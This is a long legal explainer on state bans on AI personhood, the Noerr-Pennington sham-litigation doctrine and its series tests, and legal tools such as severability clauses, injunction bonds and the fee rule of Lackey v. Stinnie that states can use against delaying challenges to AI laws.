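The early laws were mostly about animals and nature. The Idaho Legislature (2022), in *Idaho Legislation*, put its personhood ban in the part of the state code on who can be a party to a lawsuit. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 249* (2024) also covers weather and astronomical objects. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), three other states' bills copied Utah's eleven categories, and none of the state measures has an expiration date. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that a Kentucky legislator announced a bill in September 2026 that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

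Ohio's bill goes further than the Idaho and Utah laws, which deny personhood to AI systems but do not clearly prevent them from running a company. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). The bill had its third hearing in November 2025 and will lapse if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026.

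State bans on AI personhood have little immediate effect, because AI systems already had no legal personhood. The bans mainly stop state judges from recognizing it later. They could also matter in federal court, where judges often use state law to decide who can be a party.

In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project sued to overturn Utah's ban on legal personhood for animals and AI, arguing that legislators violated the state constitution by taking away the courts' power to develop the law (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025). The State of Utah (2025) replied that the group lacks standing and that the dispute is political. A win for the group would remove the ban for AI as well as animals, but it would not give any animal or AI a right.

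### Who would benefit

An AI system could benefit from legal rights only if it has interests that a court can protect, and neither scientists nor philosophers agree on how to tell whether it does. It is easier to see how its owner could benefit, since the owner might avoid liability for what the system does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer sued after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to compensate him.

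The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill similarly worries that the maker of a self-driving car could blame the AI for a crash, according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. But personhood would not automatically release the company from liability. Employees are persons, and their employers are still liable for most harm they cause at work. A company can already limit its liability by putting a risky product in a subsidiary, which is much easier than persuading a judge that its software is a person.

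Even a hopeless case may bring an advocacy group a dissent, donations and news coverage. The Ninth Circuit complained in *Naruto* that PETA seemed to be using the monkey as a pawn for its own goals. Someone suing as an AI's next friend would invite the same suspicion and could do more damage to the defendant. A temporary restraining order against deleting or retraining a model might force its developer to leave the model unchanged until the hearing, even if the developer considered it unsafe. A rival or a disgruntled user would have reason to ask for such an order whether or not they cared about the AI.

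### Whether to leave the question open

The main practical argument against the bans concerns future AI agents that pursue goals without close supervision. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, scholars cited by AI Frontiers, argue that letting such agents own property and make contracts could give them a reason to obey the law, because a court could take their assets. Fines affect how corporations behave even though corporations aren't conscious. The argument assumes that an AI would value its money enough for a fine to deter it, which nobody has shown.

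There is also a moral argument for waiting. An article in The Regulatory Review reports a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Their guesses are a good reason not to settle the matter by statute, though they are not evidence of consciousness. The article proposes that bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them.

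*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that courts should firmly refuse to treat AI systems as persons, because current systems are unlikely to be conscious and almost any legal right, including control of a company, would start a slide toward machines that outcompete people for wealth and power. AI Frontiers concedes part of this danger: a company could create huge numbers of digital "persons" and control an election if they could vote. But that possibility is a much stronger argument against giving AI systems the vote than against a narrow legal status that lets victims collect from an AI-run company.

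A legislature can repeal the bans, which are ordinary statutes, so The Regulatory Review overstates its case when it calls them permanent. For now, the bans prevent judges from changing the law gradually, though the animal cases suggest that American judges were unlikely to do so soon. The bans also don't settle who pays when an AI causes harm. Legislators mainly worried about liability could make companies liable for harm caused by the AI systems they deploy, and that rule would work whether or not a court ever recognized those systems as persons.

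## How courts tell a sham lawsuit from a real one

A company that loses business because a competitor keeps suing it might respond with an antitrust suit. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade and attempts to monopolize a market, and a company that wins such a case collects three times its losses plus its legal fees. Most antitrust claims over a competitor's lawsuits fail early because of Noerr-Pennington immunity. Under that rule, asking a court, legislature or agency for action does not violate antitrust law, even when the aim is to hurt a rival. Sham litigation is the main exception, and courts still disagree about how far it extends.

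### Where the immunity comes from

The rule began with a fight between railroads and truckers in Pennsylvania. The railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign against trucking, and the governor vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the railroads, even though they had allegedly wanted to destroy the truckers as competitors. *Free Markets and Free Speech* (Patel, 2024) recounts that the Court thought lobbying was very different from price-fixing and that officials need to hear what people want. The Court also wanted to avoid a conflict between the Sherman Act and the First Amendment right to petition.

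*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended the immunity to lobbying of executive officials. Large coal companies and a union had jointly pressed the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage, allegedly to drive small mines out of business. The Court held that the immunity applied even if that was their purpose.

The *Noerr* opinion had made an exception for petitioning that is a "mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor. The Court first applied that exception in *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972). A group of trucking companies had allegedly opposed competitors' applications for operating rights, with or without grounds. The Court confirmed that the right to petition covers courts and agencies. But it held that the competitors could go to trial, because a "pattern of baseless, repetitive claims" can amount to an abuse of the process.

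Justice Scalia explained in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991) that someone engaged in a sham uses the process itself as a weapon and does not care about the outcome. His example was a company that files frivolous objections to a competitor's license application, expecting to lose, in order to cause expense and delay. A company that really wants the government to deny the license is protected from antitrust liability, even if the denial would ruin the competitor.

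Courts now apply the same immunity to claims under other federal statutes, including racketeering and labor laws, so several of the leading cases have little to do with antitrust.

### The two-step test

*Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity* (Elhauge, 1992) described the immunity as "pockmarked with exceptions." By the early 1990s, the appeals courts also defined a sham in conflicting ways. The Supreme Court settled on a test in a case about a hotel in Palm Springs, California.

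Professional Real Estate Investors, a hotel owner, put videodisc players in its rooms and rented guests discs of more than 200 films. Columbia Pictures and seven other studios sued it for copyright infringement in 1983. Anyone who buys a disc may rent it out, but only the copyright owner may perform the film publicly, so the case turned on whether a hotel room is a public place. The courts held that it is not, so the studios lost.

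The hotel had filed a counterclaim accusing the studios of sham litigation. The theory was plausible because the studios also licensed films to hotels through a cable service and so competed with the hotel. The hotel asked for discovery to find out whether the studios had cared about winning, or whether the possible damages were too small to justify the suit.

The Supreme Court refused. Justice Thomas, in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc* (1993), set out two steps that a judge must take in order:

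1. The judge decides whether the suit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it. If a reasonable litigant could, the suit is immune and the inquiry ends.
2. Only if the suit was baseless does the judge consider motive. The question is then whether the plaintiff was trying to harm a competitor through the process of litigation, as opposed to its result.

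Most plaintiffs can easily satisfy the first step because they need only probable cause, a reasonable belief that a court might uphold the claim. The studios had probable cause because another federal appeals court had recently held that a store infringed copyright by renting films for viewing in private rooms on its premises. Thomas added that even without such a ruling, a company may bring a novel claim if a reasonable litigant would see some likelihood of success. A suit that wins is never a sham, and judges should not infer that a suit was baseless just because it lost.

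The order of the steps protects plaintiffs as much as the standard does. A company accused of filing a sham lawsuit does not have to hand over its internal emails about why it sued unless the other side first shows the case was hopeless. A judge can often decide from the court file alone whether it was.

A company that proves a lawsuit was a sham has only removed the immunity. It must still prove that the defendant broke antitrust law, which usually requires evidence of market power.

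### Lies to the court

Thomas left open whether a litigant loses its immunity by lying to a court. The Ninth Circuit treats a suit as a sham if knowing fraud deprives the whole case of legitimacy. In a case about Merck's mumps vaccine, the Third Circuit protected even intentional falsehoods told to a government agency. The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group that opposed the Merck ruling, says every other circuit to consider the question has rejected the Third Circuit's view.

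Business groups take different positions on the sham exception depending on who is suing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) filed a brief in a drug-patent case to reinforce the right to petition. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Mihov* (2026), it urged the Ninth Circuit to treat lawyers' allegedly perjured fee claims as a sham.

### When a company files many cases

The two-step test works less well for a campaign of many filings, because each filing might have a small chance of success while together they can overwhelm a competitor with legal costs. The leading decision on such campaigns came a year after the hotel case.

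Two steel companies awarded BE&K, a non-union builder, a $350 million construction contract at a plant in Pittsburg, California. BE&K alleged that unions then protested its permits automatically and filed 29 lawsuits to warn other owners against hiring non-union contractors. In *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council*, Judge Kozinski (1994) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the two-step test applies to a single suit, while *California Motor Transport* applies to a series. In a series, a court should consider whether the filer had a policy of starting cases without regard to their merits, in order to harass. A few wins would not disprove such a policy, since some suits filed that way will succeed by chance.

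But the unions had won 15 of the 29 suits, and Kozinski held that someone filing suits at random would not win more than half of them. If each suit had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of winning at least 15 would have been about one in 50 million.

A high success rate is not a complete defense in principle. The truckers in *California Motor Transport* had also won more than half of their cases, as Patel points out, yet the Supreme Court let the claim against them go ahead. Patel reads Kozinski's reasoning as limited to BE&K's allegation that the unions sued indiscriminately.

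In *Waugh Chapel*, the filers had a much worse record. Unions opposed a Maryland shopping center because its developer planned to lease space to Wegmans, a non-union supermarket chain. According to the developer, a union official threatened to "fight every project you develop where Wegmans is a tenant." Fourteen legal challenges followed, most in the names of local residents and an environmental group. Judge Diaz (2013), in *Waugh Chapel South, LLC v. United Food and Commercial Workers Union*, recounts that the challengers dropped nine permit appeals after the developer subpoenaed the unions' financial records. Their one real success was getting the county to hold a public hearing it had skipped.

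The trial judge had examined the challenges one at a time and found none of them baseless. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and three other states, held that this approach was wrong. A judge reviewing 14 old cases can't easily tell how strong each one was, especially if the challenger withdrew it before a ruling. The court looked at the whole pattern, including the withdrawals, and decided that a jury could find that the challenger had abused the courts.

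The Third Circuit reached a similar result in *Hanover 3201 Realty, LLC v. Village Supermarkets, Inc* (2015), which also concerned a planned Wegmans. This time the opponent was a direct competitor that owned a ShopRite about two miles away. According to Mondaq's *When Land Use and Antitrust Collide*, Wegmans could cancel its agreement if the developer did not get its permits within two years, so the competitor could win by delay alone. One of its objections led to a survey for a species of bat. Judge Fuentes explained that the plan would work if it made the project too expensive or delayed it until Wegmans lost patience. The court let the developer's case proceed and held that a few objections with merit would not automatically protect the rest.

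### Where the appeals courts disagree

The Second, Third, Fourth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits use a separate test for a series of filings, but the First and Seventh Circuits do not. The First Circuit's case involved a cable company that had filed 24 petitions to stop a telephone company from getting a license to compete with it. The telephone company could not show that any of the petitions was unreasonable, and the judges did not see how a jury could find that someone had ignored the merits while filing two dozen reasonable petitions. The Seventh Circuit agreed in 2020, in a case about 54 objections to a new futures exchange. It saw little logic in taking away a company's right to file a reasonable petition because the company had used that right before.

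Courts that accept a series test disagree about when it applies. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit decided a case between two property developers in Hollywood, one of whom had used California's environmental review law to challenge four of the other's hotel projects. The challenger allegedly told the hotel developer, "It will take a check to make this go away" (London, Mulligan and Richardson, 2024, *9th Circuit Reaffirms Expansive First Amendment Petition Rights in Real Estate Lawsuit*).

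The hotel developer counted twenty proceedings, including letters, objections and appeals. In *Relevant Group, LLC v. Nourmand*, Judge Smith (2024) counted four lawsuits and held that this was too few to be a series, although the Third Circuit had found four filings enough for the series test in *Hanover*. The two-step test therefore applied, and because the challenges had some merit, the court never considered the remark about the check.

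| Case | Filings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *USS-POSCO* (9th Cir. 1994) | 29 suits, 15 successful | Protected |
| *Waugh Chapel* (4th Cir. 2013) | 14 challenges, 1 successful | Sham claim could proceed |
| *Hanover* (3d Cir. 2015) | 4 challenges by a competitor | Sham claim could proceed |
| *Puerto Rico Telephone* (1st Cir. 2017) | 24 petitions, none shown to be unreasonable | Protected |
| *U.S. Futures Exchange* (7th Cir. 2020) | 54 objections in one proceeding | Protected |
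| *Relevant Group* (9th Cir. 2024) | Challenges to 4 projects | Protected under the two-step test |

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Hanover* in May 2016, although the petition asked it to decide which test governs a series.

### One sham and one real suit in *FTC v. AbbVie*

The Third Circuit's decision in *FTC v. AbbVie* (2020) illustrates the two-step test well, because the judges applied it to two similar suits and reached different results. AbbVie and its partner Besins owned a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel. When Teva and Perrigo applied to sell generic versions, AbbVie and Besins sued both for infringement. In most industries, filing a patent suit does not stop a competitor's sales, but under federal generic-drug law, a timely suit normally delays approval of the generic for up to 30 months. AbbVie could therefore profit from filing even if it later lost.

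The patent covered a gel with a particular ingredient that helps the drug pass through the skin. Teva and Perrigo had each used a different one. A patent can sometimes cover a close substitute, but an owner that gave up an ingredient to get its patent approved generally can't later argue that the patent covers it.

The applicants had listed Perrigo's ingredient in an earlier version of their claim and then deleted the list. The court held that no reasonable litigant could have expected to win the suit against Perrigo. The applicants had never listed Teva's ingredient, so AbbVie could argue that the deletion had nothing to do with it. That argument might have failed, but it was enough to make the suit against Teva real.

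The FTC also had to prove motive in the Perrigo case, and it had no document in which AbbVie admitted that its claim was worthless. The trial judge inferred motive because the experienced in-house patent lawyers who decided to sue must have known how weak the claim was, and because the companies stood to make a great deal of money from delay. The Third Circuit accepted this reasoning. AbbVie asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a court may infer motive from the weakness of a case without evidence of what the company believed, and the Court declined in June 2021.

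That ruling makes the second step much easier to satisfy. Companies rarely write down that they are suing for delay, and their discussions with lawyers are usually privileged. But the inference is risky because lawyers can be overconfident. It is safest when the decision-makers were experts and the defect was as plain as a deleted ingredient.

The trial judge had ordered AbbVie and Besins to give up $448 million in profits, which Reed Smith's *Disgorgement debunked* (2020) calls the largest award ever in a litigated FTC antitrust case. The Third Circuit canceled the award because the FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of its governing statute, which authorizes injunctions but does not mention repayment of profits. The Supreme Court read the section the same way in a separate case in 2021. The Third Circuit also upheld the trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction, so the FTC got no remedy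 even though it had proved that AbbVie kept a competitor out with a sham suit.

That result rested on the wording of one statute, and it would not prevent a competitor or customer from seeking triple damages. But it left the FTC without a way to take back the profits from a sham lawsuit.

### Rulings in 2025 and 2026

Evans Hotels wanted to redevelop a San Diego resort and was also working with SeaWorld on a hotel. In *Evans Hotels, LLC v. Unite Here! Local 30*, it alleged that unions threatened to challenge the resort in court and to oppose SeaWorld's future attractions unless SeaWorld stopped doing business with Evans. In January 2025 the Ninth Circuit protected the threats against the resort because Evans had not shown that the unions' legal arguments were baseless. It did not protect the threat against SeaWorld because, on Evans's account, the unions did not know what SeaWorld would build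 and never intended to file anything, so they couldn't have expected to win.

Evans also pointed to the unions' challenges to eight other projects over eleven years. The majority held that this was not a sham series, because Evans had not shown that the challenges kept any developer from getting a fair hearing. Judge Consuelo Callahan dissented on this point, arguing that the majority had added a requirement not found in *USS-POSCO*. She was probably right, since Kozinski had written that allegations much like these would be enough if the evidence supported them. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later panels.

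The Fourth Circuit limited its own series test the same year in a case brought by Navient, a student-loan company. Navient accused the defendants of organizing a wave of suits over automated phone calls in order to extract settlements and debt forgiveness. A jury agreed, but the trial judge overturned the verdict and the Fourth Circuit upheld that decision. According to CaseMine's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Noerr-Pennington Immunity for Contested TCPA Suits*, the suits raised an unsettled question about which dialing systems the law covers, and filing many of them did not make a real dispute a sham. The same reasoning would protect a trade association that challenges similar AI laws in a dozen states before appeals courts have ruled on them.

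In 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania let Uber and FedEx continue a racketeering suit against a personal-injury law firm and its affiliated doctors. The law firm Dechert reports that the judge rejected the defendants' claim of immunity at this early stage and noted that the immunity does not cover conduct outside the litigation process before a suit is filed. Uber and FedEx still have to prove their allegations.

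### The test applied to three AI disputes

**xAI's challenge to California's training-data law.** Judge Bernal denied xAI an injunction but found a "distinct possibility of prevailing," as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That finding practically settles the first step in xAI's favor, because immunity requires only that a reasonable litigant could hope to win. A later defeat would not change that. Even an internal memo showing that xAI sued to gain time would be irrelevant, because no court would reach the second step. An antitrust claim would also make little sense, since California doesn't compete with xAI and a ruling against the law would free xAI's rivals from it too.

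Suppose a data-center company secretly pays for 12 objections to a competitor's permits, filed in the names of local residents. The residents withdraw eight before a hearing, lose three and win one. In Virginia, where the Fourth Circuit's rule applies, this looks a lot like *Waugh Chapel*, and the competitor could probably get its case to trial. In Illinois, under the Seventh Circuit's rule, it would have to show, one by one, that the objections were baseless. In California, the outcome might depend on whether a judge counts the 12 objections as one proceeding or several.

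Paying for someone else's objection is not a sham in itself. If the residents really are worried about noise and win a limit on it, it matters little who funded them. The immunity is also stronger if the company lobbies a city council to reject the project, because a council can vote no for almost any reason. In *Evans*, the Ninth Circuit protected the unions' lobbying because San Diego's officials did what the unions asked, so the harm came from the officials' decision rather than from the process of seeking it.

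**A baseless patent suit against a start-up.** If a dominant AI company sued a start-up over a feature that the company had expressly given up to get its patent, the start-up would have a good argument after *AbbVie* on both steps of the sham test. The company's market power would help prove the rest of an antitrust claim. The start-up would have a much harder time against a patent assertion entity, which has no products of its own, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Evans* that a defendant generally cannot monopolize a market in which it doesn't compete. Patent assertion entities, the firms that depend most on nuisance settlements, are therefore among the hardest to sue successfully with this kind of claim.

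The start-up also has to get through the original suit. If it settles to save money, it will usually have to give up any claims of its own. In *Relevant Group*, the trial judge treated two settlements as strong evidence that the suits behind them had merit, and Smith largely agreed. This reasoning is weak, because defendants also settle meritless suits to avoid the expense of fighting them. Perrigo settled with AbbVie, and the courts still found AbbVie's suit a sham.

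### Should motive count for more?

The main criticism of the two-step test is that it protects any suit with a little merit, even if nobody would have brought it for the judgment alone. Judge Richard Posner described the problem in *Grip-Pak v. Illinois Tool Works* (1982). A monopolist might have a plausible claim against a tiny competitor but stand to win less than the suit would cost. It might sue anyway to see the competitor's trade secrets in discovery, raise the competitor's borrowing costs or scare off other companies. Posner thought such a suit could violate antitrust law. Thomas rejected that view in the hotel case, but Justice Stevens, joined by Justice O'Connor, endorsed it in a separate opinion. Stevens agreed that the studios' suit was real but objected to a rule that would also cover every harder case.

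Suppose a large company sues a small competitor for $500,000 with a one-in-ten chance of winning. The claim is worth $50,000 on average, and the case will cost each side $1 million. The suit is probably immune under the two-step test, but a judge following Posner's approach could conclude that the company must have expected to gain something other than the judgment.

For patterns of lawsuits, Patel proposes that courts instead weigh what the plaintiff could legitimately win against the total harm to competition, including the other side's legal costs. This would catch a campaign of suits like the one above, but it could also catch good claims. For example, a plaintiff might have a series of claims that each have a 90 percent chance of recovering $500,000, and that each cost $300,000 to bring and $600,000 to defend. The plaintiff would have good reason to bring them for the money and would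 probably win, yet the defendant's costs exceed the possible award. A defendant could also strengthen its accusation of a sham by spending more on lawyers. Posner's comparison avoids this problem because it uses the plaintiff's own costs.

Neither comparison works well for a challenge to a law. A company that sues to block an AI statute usually asks for no damages. Its legitimate gain from winning is freedom from an invalid rule, and delaying the statute gives it largely the same benefit.

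Defenders of the current test argue that a looser one would deter people with valid claims, because anyone unsure of winning would risk triple damages on top of the cost of losing. Lawsuits between competitors almost always involve some wish to do harm, so nearly every defendant could call the suit a sham and demand the plaintiff's internal messages. That would give defendants the same power to impose costs that the exception is supposed to limit. Environmental groups that often sue to stop projects would also have reason to worry, and two of them, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, joined a brief in *Relevant Group*. Stevens himself wrote that access to the courts is "far too precious a right" for courts to infer wrongdoing merely because a company seeks a competitive advantage in a doubtful case.

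BE&K's later experience supports this argument. After BE&K lost its suit accusing the unions of abusing the courts, it faced a similar accusation when the National Labor Relations Board found that it had sued to retaliate against the unions and had therefore broken labor law. In *BE&K Construction v. NLRB* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected the board's standard because it penalized suits that had failed but had a reasonable basis. The Court reasoned that such suits still have value because they let people air grievances and help the law develop.

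The defenders have the better argument for challenges to government action, where a judge who punished a bad motive might leave an unconstitutional law in place. Their case is weaker for damages suits between competitors, especially when the possible award is tiny compared with the plaintiff's costs. A judge could make that comparison from estimates of damages and legal fees before allowing discovery into motive, which would answer part of the objection about discovery. But the judge would still have to guess the chance of winning, and the plaintiff could reply that it sued to set a precedent or deter future infringement.

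## Reducing what a weak or delaying lawsuit can gain

The sham exception applies to few suits, because any claim that a reasonable litigant might win keeps its immunity. Other measures can make a weak or delaying suit less rewarding without a court having to decide whether it is a sham. The earliest are available while legislators are still writing the rule.

### Writing a law that is harder to block

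Legislators can use a severability clause to state that the rest of a law should survive if a court strikes down part of it. This reduces what a facial challenge can win. The clause works best when it identifies which provisions depend on one another. California and NetChoice, for example, have fought over whether the rest of the Design Code can stand without its grace period. Texas once went further and declared every application of an abortion law severable from the others. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to consider the applications one by one. Had it agreed, a challenger with a good claim might have had to win the same point again for each affected group.

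Precise definitions make a law harder to challenge as vague. AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of training data without saying how detailed it must be, and Sokhansanj noted in January 2026 that the attorney general had issued no guidance. Attaching a sample summary to the law would have made xAI's vagueness claim even weaker.

A narrow definition can also leave a challenger without standing. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes. The law covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit held that Kohls lacked standing because he had labeled his AI-generated video of Kamala Harris a parody, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The ruling partly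 helped Kohls, since it means the law does not reach his labeled videos. But he also feared that other people would stop sharing them. The court wanted evidence of lost shares or income, and a creator can seldom count the people who decided not to share a video.

Legislative findings help a state defend a law against a free-speech claim, which often depends on how serious the problem is and whether a narrower rule would have worked. Judges give findings weight when evidence supports them. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, relying on years of congressional hearings and further evidence gathered during the case. California lost its case over violent video games in 2011 partly because its studies showed only a correlation with aggression. Legislators who restrict chatbots should therefore record the harm, the evidence that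 chatbots contribute to it and the narrower rules they considered. A challenger can still dispute that record, but a small group may have to hire an expert to do it.

A trade-secret exemption helps protect a disclosure law against a takings claim. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that AB 2013 has no such exemption. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, which a company may accept or refuse. Hattingh considers that argument much weaker for systems already on the market when the law passed, because their developers can no longer refuse. A legislature can avoid this problem by covering only future releases or by having developers report sensitive details to a regulator in confidence. Either choice gives the public less information, and a company with an exemption may claim that an embarrassing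 fact is a trade secret. SB 53 limits that misuse by requiring developers to justify their redactions and keep the full text for five years.

The time between a law's enactment and its start date determines how urgent a lawsuit against it is. Minnesota's "nudification" ban took effect 86 days after enactment, which would have left little time for a full hearing even if xAI had sued at once. If a law starts a year after enactment, a court can often hear evidence before anyone has to comply, and a challenger has little excuse for waiting until the last week. But the people the law protects have to wait longer, and a long gap does not guarantee a final ruling. California's Design Code had a gap of more than 21 months and did not get one in that time.

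### Opposing an injunction

When a company waits to sue, the state can argue that the delay shows the company faces no urgent harm. A trial judge accepted this argument against xAI in its challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026), though an appeals court later put the law on hold. Minnesota had already won on the same argument against Franson, who waited 16 months to challenge the state's deepfake law. She said that a 2024 amendment had changed the law, but the Eighth Circuit found that the amendment affected only the timing and the penalties. She had also voted for the original law. The court upheld the denial of a preliminary injunction without deciding whether the law violates the First Amendment.

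The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the law bans political speech and that the ruling conflicts with precedent. Counting delay against a plaintiff is fairer when the plaintiff is a large company that follows state legislation than when it is someone who needs months to find a lawyer willing to work for free. Judges can account for this by excusing a delay that the plaintiff adequately explains.

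A state that expects to lose can still ask the judge for a narrow injunction, limited to the plaintiffs, the provisions they have standing to challenge and the products in evidence. It can cite *CASA* for limiting the injunction to the plaintiffs and *Moody* for the other two limits. Minnesota argued along these lines when it said that xAI had not met the burden of a facial challenge. If the judge agrees, the state can keep enforcing the rest of the law. But the injunction then doesn't protect people who have the same valid claim and are not in the suit. A trade association can add members, but an independent artist has to file her own case or persuade a judge to certify a class.

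A state may prefer to avoid the hearing by agreeing to pause enforcement of the law, as Colorado did. This saves legal costs but can delay the law longer than the state expects. Colorado's pause, reported in NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026), has no fixed end date. A state can reduce the risk by setting an end date, naming the companies the agreement covers and keeping the right to penalize violations that occur during the pause. A company with a strong case may reject those terms and ask for an injunction. The people the law would protect usually have no say in the agreement.

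### Injunction bonds

Rule 65(c) of the federal court rules requires a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction to post security "in an amount that the court considers proper." If it turns out the injunction was wrong, the defendant can collect its losses from the bond. Without a bond, it generally recovers nothing. Bonds suit disputes between businesses because a company that had to stop selling a product can usually estimate what it lost. They give a plaintiff a reason not to ask a judge to halt a rival's product on a weak claim.

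A state has more trouble putting a dollar figure on the harm from a blocked AI law. Most of that harm falls on residents, who cannot collect from the bond. Judges also often waive the bond in constitutional cases. In March 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to request security equal to the government's potential costs, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The ABA Journal's *Citing 'anti-democratic takeover' by 'activist' plaintiffs, Trump seeks money bond* reports that several judges refused such requests. One of them, Adam Abelson, wrote that courts have frequently waived bonds when a fundamental constitutional right is at stake.

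Bond amounts can seem arbitrary. Law360's *DOJ Seeking Steep Costs To Make Challengers Think Twice* describes two groups of retirees who sued over benefit cuts in the 1990s. One group faced a bond of $250 and the other a bond of $7 million. If an insurer charged 2 percent a year for the larger bond, the retirees would pay $140,000 a year to keep their injunction, and they might also have to pledge property. Large technology companies could easily afford that. Judges can consider a plaintiff's means, so they could require a substantial bond from Meta and none from a student group challenging the same law.

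### Legal fees when a legislature repeals the law

A federal statute, 42 U.S.C. 1983, lets people and companies sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. Under section 1988, a judge can order the government to pay a winning plaintiff's legal fees, an exception to the American rule that each side pays its own. A government that wins can collect fees only if the suit was frivolous. Congress meant fee awards to encourage lawyers to take civil rights cases for clients who could not pay, but a trade association that defeats a state law can ask for fees too.

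*Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) removed part of that incentive. Damian Stinnie and other Virginia drivers lost their licenses because they could not pay court debts. Stinnie owed an extra $117 because he missed a court date while in the hospital for cancer treatment, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025). In December 2018 a judge blocked the license law after finding that the drivers would probably win. About four months before the trial date, the state asked the judge to dismiss or pause the case. The legislature repealed the law in April 2020, which left nothing to decide, and the drivers asked for their attorney's fees.

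In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two against plaintiffs who sought attorney's fees after winning a preliminary injunction against a law that was later repealed. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a plaintiff prevails only when a court conclusively resolves a claim and grants lasting relief. A preliminary injunction rests on a prediction about the case, and a later repeal does not turn it into a judgment. Eleven federal appeals courts had previously allowed fees after at least some preliminary injunctions.

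The ruling changes what a state saves by repealing a law. In a hypothetical case, a group has spent $300,000 on lawyers to win a preliminary injunction. Taking the case to final judgment would cost each side another $500,000, and the group has a 70 percent chance of winning.

| State's choice | Cost of its own lawyers | What it owes the group | Expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight to final judgment | $500,000 | 70% chance of $800,000 | $1,060,000 |
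| Repeal, if a preliminary injunction earns fees | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Repeal, under *Lackey* | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Repeal was already cheaper for the state before *Lackey*. Now it costs the state nothing, and the group must absorb the $300,000 it spent on an injunction that no court overturned. Even if the state had only a 20 percent chance of losing, fighting would cost it $660,000 on average, so repeal would still save it money. These figures are realistic in scale. Karp (2025), in *Is The 'Prevailing Party' Over For Civil Rights Attys?*, reports two fee awards against the University of Florida, of $235,278 and $372,219. An appeals court canceled the larger one after *Lackey*.

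Governments had a fair complaint about the old rule. The dispute behind the smaller Florida award took less than two years, and the argument over fees took another six. Virginia also warned that legislators might not repeal an unwanted law if doing so meant paying the challenger's lawyers.

The drivers feared that governments would instead repeal laws just in time to avoid paying. Roberts called this fear speculative, partly because a plaintiff who also claims damages can keep a case alive after a repeal. A damages claim is little help to someone challenging a state AI law, since states are mostly immune from damages suits in federal court. Justice Jackson pointed out in dissent that Virginia's motor-vehicle commissioner had urged the legislature to repeal the license law, saying that repeal would end the case and relieve his department from "continuing to incur costly legal fees."

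*Lackey* is a poor way to discourage weak suits, because the only plaintiffs who lose money because of it are those who have persuaded a judge that they will probably win. A loss of $300,000 would also matter little to NetChoice's members. Cecillia Wang of the ACLU told Karp that large groups with their own donors may cope, but many small firms and solo lawyers depend on fee awards to take these cases. Angela Ciolfi, who represented the drivers, said the people harmed are the clients her organization can no longer afford to help. Both the ACLU and the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian group, supported the drivers. Congress could restore the fees by amending section 1988, much as it did for people who sue for government records.

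The ruling still lets a plaintiff collect fees from a state that settles through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge approves and can enforce. A state that wants to avoid paying those fees therefore has a reason to repeal the law or make an informal promise instead.

### Early dismissal, sanctions and repeat filers

A motion to dismiss is often the cheapest way for a private defendant to end a lawsuit, especially if the judge agrees to postpone discovery until after ruling on the motion. OpenAI ended xAI's trade-secret case this way. But strict screening before discovery can also defeat a job applicant who suspects that an AI tool rejected her because of her age, since the employer and its software vendor have the evidence. Before ruling, a judge could let the applicant ask one narrow question, such as how the tool scored applicants over 40.

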